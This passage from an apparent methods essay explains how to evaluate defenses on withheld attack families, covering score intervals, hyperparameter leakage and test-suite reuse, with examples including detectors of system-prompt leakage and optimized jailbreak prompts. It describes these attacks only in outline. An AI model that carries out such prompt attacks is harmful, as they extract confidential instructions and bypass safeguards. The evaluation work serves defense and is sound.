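$$\text{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)},$$

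where Acc is the model's accuracy when the attack has strength $\varepsilon_k$, and ATA is the best accuracy that a reference network reached at that strength after training against *A* itself. A score of 100 means that the model does as well as if it had trained on the attack. The score thus allows for the difficulty of each attack, much as the extra copy trained on all *K* families does in a rotation.

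The models trained against L∞ attacks, which cap the change to each pixel value, gave the study's best-known result:

| Strength of L∞ attack in training | Accuracy on ordinary photos | Score on L∞ attack | Mean score on six withheld attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
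| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Up to a strength of 4, training harder against L∞ attacks also helped against the six withheld attacks, which included fog, snow and elastic warping. Between strengths of 8 and 32, the score on the L∞ attack rose from 82.6 to 88.1, while the mean on the withheld attacks fell from 42.2 to 31.8. A developer who tested only on the training attack would have picked a strength of 16 and ended up with a model that did worse on the withheld attacks and on ordinary photos.

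Training against L2 attacks worked better, with a mean of 50.7 on the withheld attacks. Training against L∞ and L2 together took twice the computing power and raised the mean to 50.9. Both attacks make small changes to pixels, so adding the second did little to prepare the model for snow.

These are 2019 models of modest size, so the results are weak evidence about today's defenses. They do show that robustness to a familiar attack and robustness to unfamiliar ones can change in opposite directions.

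A developer reading the table would also be tempted to choose strength 4 because it has the best mean on the withheld attacks, but that would be using the test to pick a setting. The 2019 version included no attacks for such decisions, but Kaufmann and colleagues added them in the 2023 revision.

### A fixed test set with new attack types

Some datasets come with an official test set that includes attack types missing from the training set. Using this test set takes one training run instead of *K*, but the score mixes familiar and unfamiliar attacks in whatever proportion the dataset's makers chose.

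When Boyd and colleagues trained D-NetPAD on all seven attack types and tested it on the LivDet-Iris 2020 competition data, it missed 12.08% of the attacks, a far lower rate than in the rotation. But only 81 of the 7,101 attacks (eyes displayed on an e-ink reader) were of a type missing from its training data. The difference between catching all 81 and missing all 81 is about one percentage point, so the score mainly measures how well D-NetPAD detects familiar types of attack from unfamiliar sources.

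NSL-KDD, an old collection of network-connection records, has a larger share of new types. Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, trained six standard models on it. The models' accuracy was at least 99.6% on records held out at random from the training set, but between 76.8% and 80.5% on the official test set.

Chakravorty and Elsayed attribute the gap to attack types that are either absent from the training set or very rare in it. XGBoost, the most accurate model, missed every attack of three absent types: 293 of "mailbomb", 331 of "snmpguess" and 178 of "snmpgetattack". It also missed all 1,231 password-guessing attacks, which made up 30% of its misses, even though the training set had 53 examples of that type. But it caught 99% of attacks from another absent type, "saint", probably because these resemble a network-scanning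 attack that is common in the training set.

So the official test set measures the effect of rarity as well as novelty. A rotation would separate the two, since each fold removes one type completely and leaves the others unchanged.

Severo, Quincozes and Dias (2026) found what looks like the opposite pattern in *Jev-IDS*, a pilot on 300 NSL-KDD records. They gave Jev, one of the hosted models from the web-attack study, a labeled example of each broad category of traffic. It caught 83.8% of attacks whose specific type was absent from the pool of examples, compared with 79.0% of attacks overall. Novelty presumably didn't help. The new types may have been easier to spot, and Jev may have seen them in pretraining, since NSL-KDD has been public since 2009. Without a score for the same types when they are in the pool, nobody can tell how their absence affected detection.

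### A near-perfect result

The prompt-leakage rotation in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* gave the opposite result to the iris study. Its detector, AdvGuard, caught every withheld attack in three folds and 99.90% in the fourth, averaging 99.98% with no false alarms.

AdvGuard's result may reflect real generalization. AdvGuard links each query to the most similar earlier query if the two are similar enough, and the linked queries form clusters. An outlier test picks out the clusters with an unusually large total similarity, and a neural network classifies them. The network receives only the pattern of links and their strengths, not the text, so it may recognize any tool that keeps reworking one request, whatever the wording.

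The same fact makes the test easier than it sounds. Four tools with different algorithms may be close to a single family once the detector has discarded the text. Each fold would then withhold one version of a pattern and leave the other three in training.

Some evidence also suggests that AdvGuard hardly needs to train on attacks. In a separate experiment on attacks mixed into ordinary conversations, the part of the system that reads one prompt at a time caught 69% of attacks. Adding the outlier test raised this to 100% without any contribution from the neural network. The outlier test compares the largest cluster's total with the mean and standard deviation of the current totals. It doesn't train on attacks, so withholding a family doesn't affect it. If it also accounts for most of the detections in the folds, the fold results are weak evidence of how well training on three families carries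 over to a fourth.

The harmless data may have been easy as well. AdvGuard raised no false alarms in the folds, but it flagged up to 3.4% of harmless queries in the paper's other tests. Its recall on the same four attack families was also lower in some of those tests, falling as low as 91.14%. Withholding a family shouldn't make its attacks easier to catch, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers built the tests. The folds used balanced sets of query clusters, while the other tests hid attacks in a mostly harmless stream.

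Three further experiments would help decide between these explanations. The first would run the outlier test alone in every fold. If it catches nearly everything, the neural network's training made little difference. The second would replace the harmless test data with conversations where a user keeps revising one piece of writing, since these also produce clusters of similar queries. The third would withhold all the rephrasing tools and test on attacks that succeed with a single query.

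### The sample is the families

Suppose a tester runs eight folds with 1,000 attacks in each and wants a margin of error. The defense's robust accuracy on the withheld families is 62, 55, 48, 41, 37, 30, 24 and 15%, for a mean of 39.0%.

The usual formula for a percentage treats the 8,000 attacks as independent:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.39\times 0.61}{8000}}\approx 0.011.$$

This gives 39.0%, plus or minus 1.1 points. The margin is a roughly correct estimate of how much the mean would move if the tester collected another 8,000 attacks from the same eight families. It is badly misleading for a claim about new threats, because those will come from other families. For that claim, the sample size is eight, the number of families, no matter how many attacks each family contains.

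The standard deviation of the eight scores is 15.8 points. Dividing by the square root of 8 gives a standard error of 5.6. With so few scores the standard deviation is itself uncertain, so the tester multiplies by 2.365, from the *t* distribution with seven degrees of freedom, instead of the usual 1.96:

$$39.0\pm 2.365\times\frac{15.8}{\sqrt{8}}\approx 39.0\pm 13.2.$$

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 26% to 52%, which is twelve times as wide as the interval from pooling. Seventy-six attacks, each from a different family, would estimate the mean about as precisely as these 8,000 attacks from eight families.

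Adding families would narrow the interval much more than adding attacks to each family. Chance variation within families accounts for less than 1% of the variance among the eight scores, so using 80,000 attacks would leave the interval almost unchanged. With the same spread among scores, sixteen families would reduce the margin to 8.4 points, and about 41 would reduce it to 5 points.

Even the wider interval is only about the average family. A defender may care more about the next one, and single families vary far more than averages do. If the scores follow a bell curve, a 95% range for one new family is

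$$39.0\pm 2.365\times 15.8\times\sqrt{1+\tfrac18}\approx 39.0\pm 39.7,$$

or from 0 to about 79%. Eight folds with this much spread say very little about how the defense will do against the next family.

Repeating the test doesn't increase the number of families. Chakravorty and Elsayed ran their NSL-KDD experiments with ten random seeds, and accuracy varied by less than one point. XGBoost's accuracy didn't vary at all, yet its detection rate on new attack types ranged from 0% to 99%. The 5,400 decisions that Severo and colleagues report for their pilot all concern the same 300 records, tested with three detectors, two amounts of labeled data and three seeds.

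### Comparing two defenses

The same reasoning applies to claims that one defense generalizes better than another. Li and colleagues deserve credit for publishing every fold along with the mean and standard deviation across attack types, which makes it possible to check their comparison with MC-PixBiS. The figures are averages of the two error rates, on visible-light and infrared images:

| Withheld attack | MC-PixBiS | Li and colleagues' detector | Difference (points) |
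|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 45.45% | 35.66% | 9.79 |
| Fake head | 48.14% | 0.83% | 47.31 |
| Printed photo | 0.02% | 0.03% | −0.01 |
| Replayed video | 0.00% | 0.07% | −0.07 |
| Rigid mask | 0.87% | 0.20% | 0.67 |
| Flexible mask | 19.16% | 7.13% | 12.03 |
| Paper mask | 4.44% | 0.44% | 4.00 |
| Mean | 16.87% | 6.34% | 10.53 |

Both detectors were tested on the same families, so the analysis should use the difference between their scores within each fold. This removes the variation that comes from some families being harder for both detectors. The mean of the seven differences has a standard error of 6.4 points and a 95% interval from −5 to 26. Nearly two-thirds of the total advantage comes from fake heads. The new detector was clearly better on that attack and never more than a tenth of a point worse on any other, but seven families are too few to establish a general lead of 10 points.

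The mean also describes the new detector poorly. Five of its seven error rates are below 1%, but the glasses fold is at 35.66%. The standard deviation is 13.18 percentage points, so a *t* interval for the mean error would run from about −6% to 19%, which includes impossible negative values. When scores are this skewed, the individual fold results are more informative than any interval.

AdvGuard's results cause a different problem. Its four scores are almost identical, so the formula gives a margin of less than 0.1 points, which understates the uncertainty of testing only four families. A better approach is to bound the share of families that would defeat the detector, given that none of the four tested did. If a share *p* of all families would defeat it, the probability that it handles all four families in a random draw is $(1-p)^4$, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches 53%. Four successes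 in four folds are thus compatible with a detector that about half of all families would defeat. A tester would need 59 successes in a row to bring the upper bound on *p* below 5%.

### What the interval leaves out

The families are not a random sample of the threats that the defense will meet, though all of these calculations treat them as one. Testers use published attacks, usually with working code, which developers are also most likely to have prepared for. Attackers don't choose at random either. One who has tried all eight families in the example will use the one that leaves the defense with 15% robust accuracy, well below the mean of 39%. This is a good reason to report the worst fold as prominently as the average.

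Large collections reduce uncertainty less than their size suggests. For *Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) assembled 679,097 fake videos of 2,875 people, using 14 physical and 40 digital attack methods. They applied the full range of methods to each person, so a detector can't succeed by learning which people appear in fake videos. If the 54 methods were independent families with the spread in the example, the margin of error would be 4.3 points. But Liu and colleagues group the methods into a hierarchy of related types, so the 54 scores would contain less information than scores from 54 unrelated families.

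The folds are also not independent. In an eight-family rotation, any two folds share six training families, and each trains on the family that the other withholds. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) traces the correlation between test results to these two kinds of overlap. Folds often share harmless training data too, so a poor choice of that data can lower every score.

Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one fold's score and $\tau$ the covariance between two folds. The variance of the mean is

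$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{\sigma^2+(K-1)\tau}{K}.$$

The standard calculation divides the observed variance of the scores by *K*, which gives $(\sigma^2-\tau)/K$ on average. When the covariance $\tau$ is positive, this estimate is too small by $\tau$. *Estimating the standard error of cross-Validation-Based estimators of classifier performance* (2019) analyzes this bias for ordinary cross-validation, where the folds are random groups of test items.

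Even a correlation as small as 0.1 between the fold scores in the example would raise the standard error from 5.6 to 7.7 points and widen the interval from 26–52% to about 21–57%.

The tester can't estimate the correlation from the eight scores. A high covariance moves all of them up or down together, which in a single rotation looks the same as a better or worse defense. In *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved that no formula can estimate this variance without bias for every distribution of data, and showed that simple estimates can be far too small. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) covers several alternatives that accept some bias.

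The theorem applies to a single run of cross-validation. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) gets around it by repeating the whole procedure with new random seeds and measuring how much the mean varies between repeats. A tester can do this with a rotation by drawing new splits of the harmless data and retraining every copy, which is worth doing if the computing budget allows. But every repeat uses the same eight families, so the spread between repeats measures chance variation from training and splitting, not how different the mean would have been with eight other families.

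The tester in the example should therefore publish all eight scores. They can then state in the summary that the mean was 39%, the worst family scored 15%, and the 95% interval of 26–52% assumes randomly chosen families and independent folds.

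## Choosing settings without consulting the withheld threat

A tester can keep a family out of training in every fold and still let it influence the defense. The tester must also choose how long to train, where to set the alarm threshold and how large a model to use, and the obvious way is to try several values and keep whichever scores best on the withheld family.

Suppose a tester withholds encoded requests and trains a prompt filter with 20 different settings. Its robust accuracy on encoded requests ranges from 31% to 52%, and the tester reports 52%. The split was correct because no encoded request entered training, but the tester still used encoded requests to choose the setting. A defender facing an unseen attack has no such scores to compare and could easily pick the setting that gets 31%. Testing on fresh encoded requests wouldn't expose the problem, because the chosen setting may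 really suit encoding. The 52% estimates how well the filter does after someone has tuned it for encoding, but the tester wanted to measure how well it does against an unseen attack.

Comparisons with rival defenses can leak information about the withheld family in the same way. A researcher might run five versions of a rival defense and report whichever does best, or worst, on that family.

Choosing settings without the test data makes little difference to the results when similar data is available. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) examines the choice of checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through training. Robustness often peaks before adversarial training ends, so stopping early helps. The checkpoint that did best on the test images misclassified 46.7% of attacked images, and one chosen on separate validation images misclassified 46.9%. But the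 validation images came under the same attack as the test images. A tester who withholds a whole family of attacks has no validation data from that family and has to choose settings using something else.

### Three selection rules

Researchers in domain generalization have the same problem. They train a model on data from several sources, or domains, and want it to work on a source it has never seen. The sources might be photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same objects, or X-rays from different hospitals. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, distinguish three ways to choose settings, which carry over to attacks:

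| Rule | How it works with attack families | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | Set aside some attacks from every training family and keep the setting that does best on them | New threats resemble the training families |
| Withheld-source validation | Withhold each training family in turn and keep the setting with the best average on the withheld ones | Known and new families come from one population |
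| Test-source selection | Keep the setting that does best on the family withheld for the final test | The defender can consult a threat before meeting it |

In each fold, *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* splits the three known families into 80% for training and 20% for validation, so it has the data for pooled validation.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared the rules on seven image datasets and nine training methods, with 20 settings per method. They ran the study three times, training 45,900 neural networks in total. The table gives accuracy for plain training, which just minimizes the average error over all sources, and for invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features that work the same way in every source. In Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the relation between a digit's color and its label changes from source to source.

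| Selection rule | Plain training, all seven datasets | Plain training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 67.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Withheld-source validation | 63.8% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test-source selection | 68.9% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM beats plain training on Colored MNIST by 11.7 points with test-source selection but trails it by 0.2 points with pooled validation. A paper that reported only test-source selection would seem to show a large improvement, but nobody could obtain it without access to the test source. On average across all seven datasets, no method beat plain training by more than one point under any selection rule.

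Withheld-source validation surprisingly did worse than pooled validation, even though it more closely resembles the final test. Most of the 3.2-point gap for plain training comes from Colored MNIST; on the other six datasets the gap averages 0.8 points. Colored MNIST has only three sources, so with one reserved for the test and another for validation, each trial model trains on a single source. A setting that suits such a model may not suit the final one.

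Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that anyone who proposes a training method also specify how to choose its settings, because the method is incomplete without that. They also recommend that researchers who use the test source for selection label those results and state how they limited access to that source. They limited themselves to 20 queries per method, one for each setting, and did not choose among checkpoints. Even with this limit, they don't regard the resulting scores as a valid benchmark.

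Later papers have followed this advice unevenly. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognizing human activities from sensor data, mainly uses pooled validation, adds test-source selection, and warns about the weaknesses of each. *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) uses test-source selection for Colored MNIST but pooled validation for another dataset. *PEER pressure* (2025) tunes its settings on the test dataset, citing earlier work that did the same, but also reports a comparison that selects models on other data. All three disclose how they made their selections, so readers can at least discount the affected scores.

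### Measuring the leak

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured how much test-source selection can add to a score. They define the possible leakage as the accuracy with test-source selection minus the accuracy with pooled validation. They used two image datasets with six sources each, trained on three sources and tested on the other three, then swapped the groups. They also varied how many test sources had to share one setting. The leakage, in percentage points, was:

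| Test sources sharing a setting | NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | NICO++: autumn, rock, dim | DomainNet: quickdraw, real, sketch | DomainNet: clipart, infograph, painting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.04 |

The leakage shrinks because a single setting can rarely be the best for every source. If $a_k(h)$ is the accuracy on test source *k* with setting *h*, then

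$$\max_h \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k(h)\;\le\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_h a_k(h).$$

The left side uses one setting for all *K* sources, while the right side uses a separate one for each, which can't do worse. A rotation that uses the best setting for each fold corresponds to the right side, so requiring one setting for all folds would reduce the leak. It wouldn't remove the leak, because someone can still choose that setting by looking at the average over withheld families.

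These leaks are small, but the same subtraction for IRM on Colored MNIST gives 18.4 points. The size of the leak depends on how much the best setting for the test source differs from the best setting for the training sources. For withheld attacks, the leak could fall anywhere in that range.

Yu and colleagues also point out a leak that a correct selection rule can't prevent. Researchers usually narrow the range of settings before the search begins, to save computing time. If they already know from earlier test results which values work, the test data influences which settings they search. The next section covers how this leak builds up across papers and teams.

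### Nested folds

Withheld-source validation, applied inside every fold of a rotation, gives nested leave-one-threat-out. The outer loop withholds a family for the test, and the inner loop withholds a second one to choose the setting:

```
for each family i:                          # outer fold
    for each setting s:
        for each family j other than i:     # inner fold
            train on all families except i and j, using s
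            set the alarm threshold on harmless data
            inner[j] = score on family j
        value[s] = mean of inner
    best = the setting with the highest value
    train on all families except i, using best
    set the alarm threshold on harmless data
    result[i] = score on family i           # choose nothing after this
report every result[i] and the setting each fold chose
```

With eight families and 20 settings, the inner loops take 8 × 7 × 20 = 1,120 training runs. Half of these are duplicates. A run that omits families 3 and 5 is the same whether the outer loop is withholding 3 or 5, so the tester can train it once and use its score on family 5 in choosing the setting for the fold that withholds 3, and its score on family 3 for the fold that withholds 5. There are 28 pairs of families, so sharing reduces the inner runs to 28 × 20 = 560. Either way, the outer loop adds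 8 final runs.

Sharing runs across folds works only if a script selects the settings, because a person who looks through all 560 runs will see scores on every family, including the one each fold is supposed to withhold. The tester can treat the choice of checkpoint as part of the setting, which requires scoring more saved copies of the model but no more training.

The folds may choose different settings, which is acceptable because the nested score measures the whole procedure, including how it picks settings. To choose settings for the copy to be deployed, the tester can run the inner loop once more over all eight families.

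Nesting keeps the withheld family out of the choice of settings but doesn't guarantee a good choice. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, compared nesting with pooled validation on image datasets. The study's rule kept the 16 of 64 settings with the best pooled validation scores, then chose the one with the highest average accuracy on withheld training sources after a penalty for uneven results. Zaveri developed the rule on two datasets and fixed it before testing on two others, with 14 test sources in total.

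Accuracy was 0.10 points higher with the rule than with pooled validation alone (95% interval −0.69 to +0.96). The rule did better on five test sources and worse on nine, even though all 14 settings it picked had looked better on the withheld training sources.

Pooled validation also needs far fewer training runs. It takes 20 per fold, or 160 in all, the same number a tester would need to try every setting and pick the one with the best test score. A tester can therefore avoid consulting the withheld family without doing any extra training.

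But attack families may differ from each other in ways that image sources don't. In the ImageNet-UA study, the training strength that worked best against the familiar attack wasn't the best against the withheld ones. That is a reason to validate on unfamiliar attacks if the budget allows, though Zaveri's result suggests this won't help much.

### A few fixed development threats

If 568 runs are too many, a tester could reserve two of the eight families as development threats. The other six take turns as the withheld family. In each fold, the tester trains on the remaining five with each of the 20 settings, keeps the copy that does best on the two development threats, and tests it on the withheld family. This takes 6 × 20 = 120 runs, and the chosen copy needs no retraining.

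| Design | Training runs | Families with a final score | Withheld family affects the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best test score in each fold | 160 | 8 | Yes |
| Pooled validation | 160 | 8 | No |
| Nested folds, with shared runs | 568 | 8 | No |
| Two development threats | 120 | 6 | No |

The saving has drawbacks. Each copy trains on five families instead of seven, so it may do worse than the defense that the tester would deploy. The mean is taken over six final scores instead of eight, so with the same spread as in the earlier example, its 95% margin would grow from 13.2 to 16.6 points. Two families also decide every setting, so a poor pair can lead to bad settings in every fold.

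Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, give evidence on how much the choice of development data matters. They predicted deaths in intensive care, using some regions of the United States for training, patients with no recorded region for validation and another region for the test. In one experiment they added a misleading feature, a copy of the true outcome that was wrong for 10% of training patients on average, 50% of validation patients and 90% of test patients. With plain training, the AUC on the test region was 0.305 when they chose settings by pooled validation and 0.678 when they chose them on the validation group.

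The validation group helped because Zhang and colleagues had placed it halfway between training and test. On the unmodified records and on two chest X-ray tasks, plain training had an AUC 0.008 to 0.021 lower when settings were chosen on a separate group than when they were chosen with pooled validation. A tester picking development threats is in this less favorable position, because nobody knows where the next attack will lie. The best available choice is probably two families that differ from the training families and from each other.

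### A lead that depends on one setting

*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, by Mohammed Alshaalan and Miguel Rodrigues, shows how much can hang on a setting from outside the folds. Their detector targets prompts in which an attacker has added an optimized string of text to a harmful request. It processes the prompt one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and measures how uncertain the language model is about what comes next. It then keeps a running total:

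$$W_t=\max\{0,\;W_{t-1}+Z_t-k\}.$$

$Z_t$ is the uncertainty at token *t*, relative to its usual level in the developer's instructions to the model. The detector raises an alarm when the total, $W_t$, reaches a threshold. The slack, *k*, is normally zero or more, and a larger value makes the detector less sensitive to small rises. When *k* is −0.5, the total grows by half a unit per token even if the uncertainty stays at its usual level, so the detector becomes more sensitive.

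The rival method looks for stretches of improbable text, and its main setting is the length of the stretch. Alshaalan and Rodrigues ran rotations with three, four and five attack families on six language models. They report F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct:

| Families in the rotation | Detector, slack −0.5 | Detector, slack 0 | Rival, best length in each fold |
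|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Changing the slack from −0.5 to 0, the standard value, lowers the new detector's score by about 0.04, which is more than its lead.

The paper's conclusion mentions the "same qualitative trend on held-out attack families" but omits the appendix's disclosure that the F1 lead disappears at the standard setting.

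The main benchmark results support a slack of −0.5, which gave a higher F1 than 0 on all six models, with a mean of 0.846 against 0.814. But that benchmark contains all five attack families, so choosing the slack from it would mean consulting every family that the rotation later withholds. A nested test would set the slack in each fold using only the other families. This might well give −0.5 in most folds, and then the small lead would stand. The detector needs no training, so the nested test would only require rescoring prompts.

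The rival's scores use the best of five lengths for each model and withheld family, chosen separately for F1 and for AUC. Selecting the length on the test source favors the rival, so the new detector could be somewhat better under a fair rule even though the two tie at slack 0. A fair comparison needs one rule for both methods, and neither of the detector's columns provides it.

### Spotting these choices in a paper

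A reader can start by listing everything that the training run doesn't determine, then look for the data that decided each item. If a paper gives a learning rate, a threshold and a stopping point but no validation set, the withheld family may have decided some of them. Several other signs are worth checking:

- The leave-one-out table uses a different setting from the main results, as with the slack.
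- A caption has the word "best" next to "per fold" or "per family". The reader should find out what score made it the best.
- One method has 20 settings to choose from and its rival has only the default, or the two use different selection rules.
- The selection rule changes from one dataset to another without a reason.
- The paper justifies a choice by citing earlier work. That work may have chosen it on the same test data.
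- The search covers a suspiciously narrow range, with no explanation of where the range came from.

Results vary randomly between training runs, so researchers may also have to choose which trained copy to use. Kisielewicz and colleagues trained ModernBERT ten times without path-traversal attacks, and the copies escalated between 50% and 81% of those attacks. For several later analyses they needed a single copy and used the one that reached 81%. This choice depends on results from the withheld family, but they disclose it and explain that it favors ModernBERT, one of the existing approaches they compare with the newer hosted models.

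Their other choices depend less on the withheld threat. The step that turns raw scores into probabilities uses only harmless requests and the known families. They used 5% of the data, set aside before the split, to check the wording of their questions to the hosted models. That portion probably included every attack family, but they had written the wording before any run and didn't change it afterwards.

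## How repeated use turns a fixed suite into a tuning target

Good selection rules keep the withheld attacks from influencing a defense until the final test. After that test, the tester builds any later defense knowing the score. If she tests it on the same suite, the second result is weaker evidence than the first.

### How scores get back into the design

The simplest case involves a single team. Suppose a team's prompt filter blocks 70% of the attacks in a held-out suite. The team tries a shorter input window, sees the score drop to 68%, and changes it back. Adding a second classifier raises the score to 73%, so the team keeps it. After fifty rounds of this, the team has used the suite to make fifty design choices, although nobody trained on a test attack or even looked at one. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, says the problem starts with the first change. Once a team modifies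 a model because of a score, the model depends on the test data, and the usual reason for trusting the next score no longer holds.

Some of what the team learns this way applies beyond the suite. A base64 decoder, for example, will also work on prompts that nobody has written yet. But a change that merely happens to suit the attacks in this suite raises the score too, so the team keeps both kinds.

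Publication can have the same effect even if nobody tests twice. Suppose twenty teams each build one filter and run it on the suite once, and only the team with the best score publishes. Readers see one filter tested once, but its score is the best of twenty. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treats this as a problem of false discovery, because when enough classifiers are tested on the same data, it is hard to guarantee that none of the scores is misleading.

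Other teams then copy the winning design. A new team takes over the published architecture and thresholds, replaces one component, and tests the result once. It can truthfully report a single query, but it started from a design selected using twenty earlier queries, so its score partly reflects that design's luck on the suite as well as its merits. The relevant count is the total number of queries by all teams, which nobody tracks for a public suite.

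### One score, a fixed list and a conversation

The case for trusting a first score is simple. Suppose a suite has *n* items drawn independently from the population that the tester cares about, and someone finished the defense without consulting them. If *p* is the defense's true success rate and $\hat p$ its rate on the suite, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$P\big(|\hat p-p|>\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

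*Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) calculates how large a test set must be. Keeping the error in a measured score to at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ requires $n\ge\ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ items. For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, that is 738 items.

Now suppose the tester has *k* defenses and fixed all of them before seeing any score. Each one has its own small chance of a misleading result. The chance that at least one misleads is no greater than the sum of these chances, so the requirement becomes

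$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The number of items needed grows only logarithmically with the number of defenses. Testing 100 defenses takes 1,659 items, and testing 1,000 takes 2,120. Since the guarantee covers every defense on the list, it also covers whichever one scores best. For a fixed list, the error grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, so a tester with a large suite can compare many finished defenses with little added error.

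A developer who reacts to scores bases each new version on earlier results instead of working through a fixed list. Suppose she notices only whether each score beats her previous best. Her second version then has two possible forms, depending on the first result, her third has four, and her hundredth has $2^{99}$. She builds only one of these, but the suite's scores helped determine which one. To guarantee that her final score is accurate, the suite has to be accurate for every version she might have built.

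*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, represents these possibilities as a tree, with a new branch for each possible answer. Replacing *k* in the formula with the size of the tree, $2^k$, makes the possible error grow roughly as $\sqrt{k/n}$, because the logarithm of $2^k$ is proportional to *k*. In this example, a guarantee for 100 rounds requires about 14,600 items instead of 1,659. If she also reacts to the exact scores, the tree has many more branches and the requirement rises further. She could avoid the problem by using a new test set for every version, but Hubis and colleagues' formula for that approach implies that she would need about 166,000 items in total.

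### A vote among coin flips

The tree gives an upper limit on the damage, and a developer might never get near it. But a very simple procedure shows that error of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ can really happen. The textbook's version goes like this:

1. Create *k* predictors that label every possible input "attack" or "harmless" by coin flip.
2. Test them all on the suite and keep those that score above 50%.
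3. Build a final predictor that takes a majority vote among the ones kept.

With a suite of 1,000 items, the expected results are roughly these:

| Random predictors tested | Best single score | Score of the vote | True accuracy of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 57% | 50% |
| 400 | 55% | 64% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 72% | 50% |

Each predictor that survives step 2 is right on about 51.3% of these items. That edge is tiny, but the predictors guess independently, so a vote among hundreds of them has a large edge on the same items. On new items, each predictor is still right only about half the time.

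In the first column of scores, where the list of predictors is fixed, going from 100 predictors to 1,000 raises the best score by about one point. The vote is a single extra predictor, but its design depends on all the earlier scores. Its false lead grows with the square root of the number of queries, so quadrupling the queries from 100 to 400 doubles the lead from 7 points to 14.

Overfitting a test set through repeated queries is harder when there are more classes. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that, in the worst case, the number of queries needed for a given false gain grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. They also designed attacks on the ImageNet test set, which has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 categories. Their best attack gained only about 3 points with 5,000 queries, even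 with help from a good existing model. A prompt filter usually has only two classes, block and allow, so it gets little of this protection.

Developers often build a filter by keeping the components that scored well and combining them, though no sensible developer would use components that guess at random.

### Freedman's paradox

Statisticians knew about this problem well before machine-learning benchmarks existed. In 1983 David Freedman simulated an analyst who looks for variables that explain an outcome, keeps the promising ones, and then fits a model to the same data. In Hardt's example, a researcher has measurements of hundreds of foods, picks out those that correlate with blood pressure, fits a regression on them, and runs a standard significance test. The result can be significant even if no food has any effect, which is known as Freedman's paradox. This happens because the test is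 valid only if the researcher chose the foods before looking at the data.

A holdout set can fail in the same way. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 attributes of random noise and a label assigned by coin flip, and split them evenly between a training set and a holdout set. Their hypothetical analyst is fairly careful, keeping an attribute only if it correlates with the label in the same direction in both sets, and strongly enough in each. From those attributes, she takes the 500 with the largest correlations in the training set and combines their votes to predict the label.

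Her classifier was right on more than 63% of the holdout set, though no classifier could truly do better than 50%. Checking each attribute on the holdout set was what spoiled it. Every check was a query, and the final classifier was built from the answers. (The same paper proposes Thresholdout, a procedure that limits what each query reveals.)

Someone building an attack detector could easily tune it to the held-out suite. She might list thousands of features of a prompt, such as odd punctuation or sudden changes of topic, find those that seem to work in training, and confirm each one on the held-out suite before including it. Confirming them feels careful, but she would also need to test the finished detector on different data, because the suite has already been used to choose its features.

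### The luck of eight threats

These calculations use the number of items as the sample size, and attack suites often have thousands. But for a claim about new threats, the sample size is the number of families, usually a handful, which makes selection a much larger problem.

Suppose a team builds many versions of a defense that are all equally good against the threats they will eventually meet. On any one threat, a version's result differs from its true average by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 points, independently of the other versions and threats. The suite contains eight threats. A version's average over the suite then has a standard deviation of $10/\sqrt8\approx3.5$ points. The team publishes the version with the best average, which on expectation exceeds its true level by

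$$c_N\times\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n},$$

where σ is the standard deviation for one threat, *n* is the number of threats, and $c_N$ is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.87 for 20 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

| Versions tested | False gain if results vary by 10 points | False gain if results vary by 3 points |
|---|---|---|
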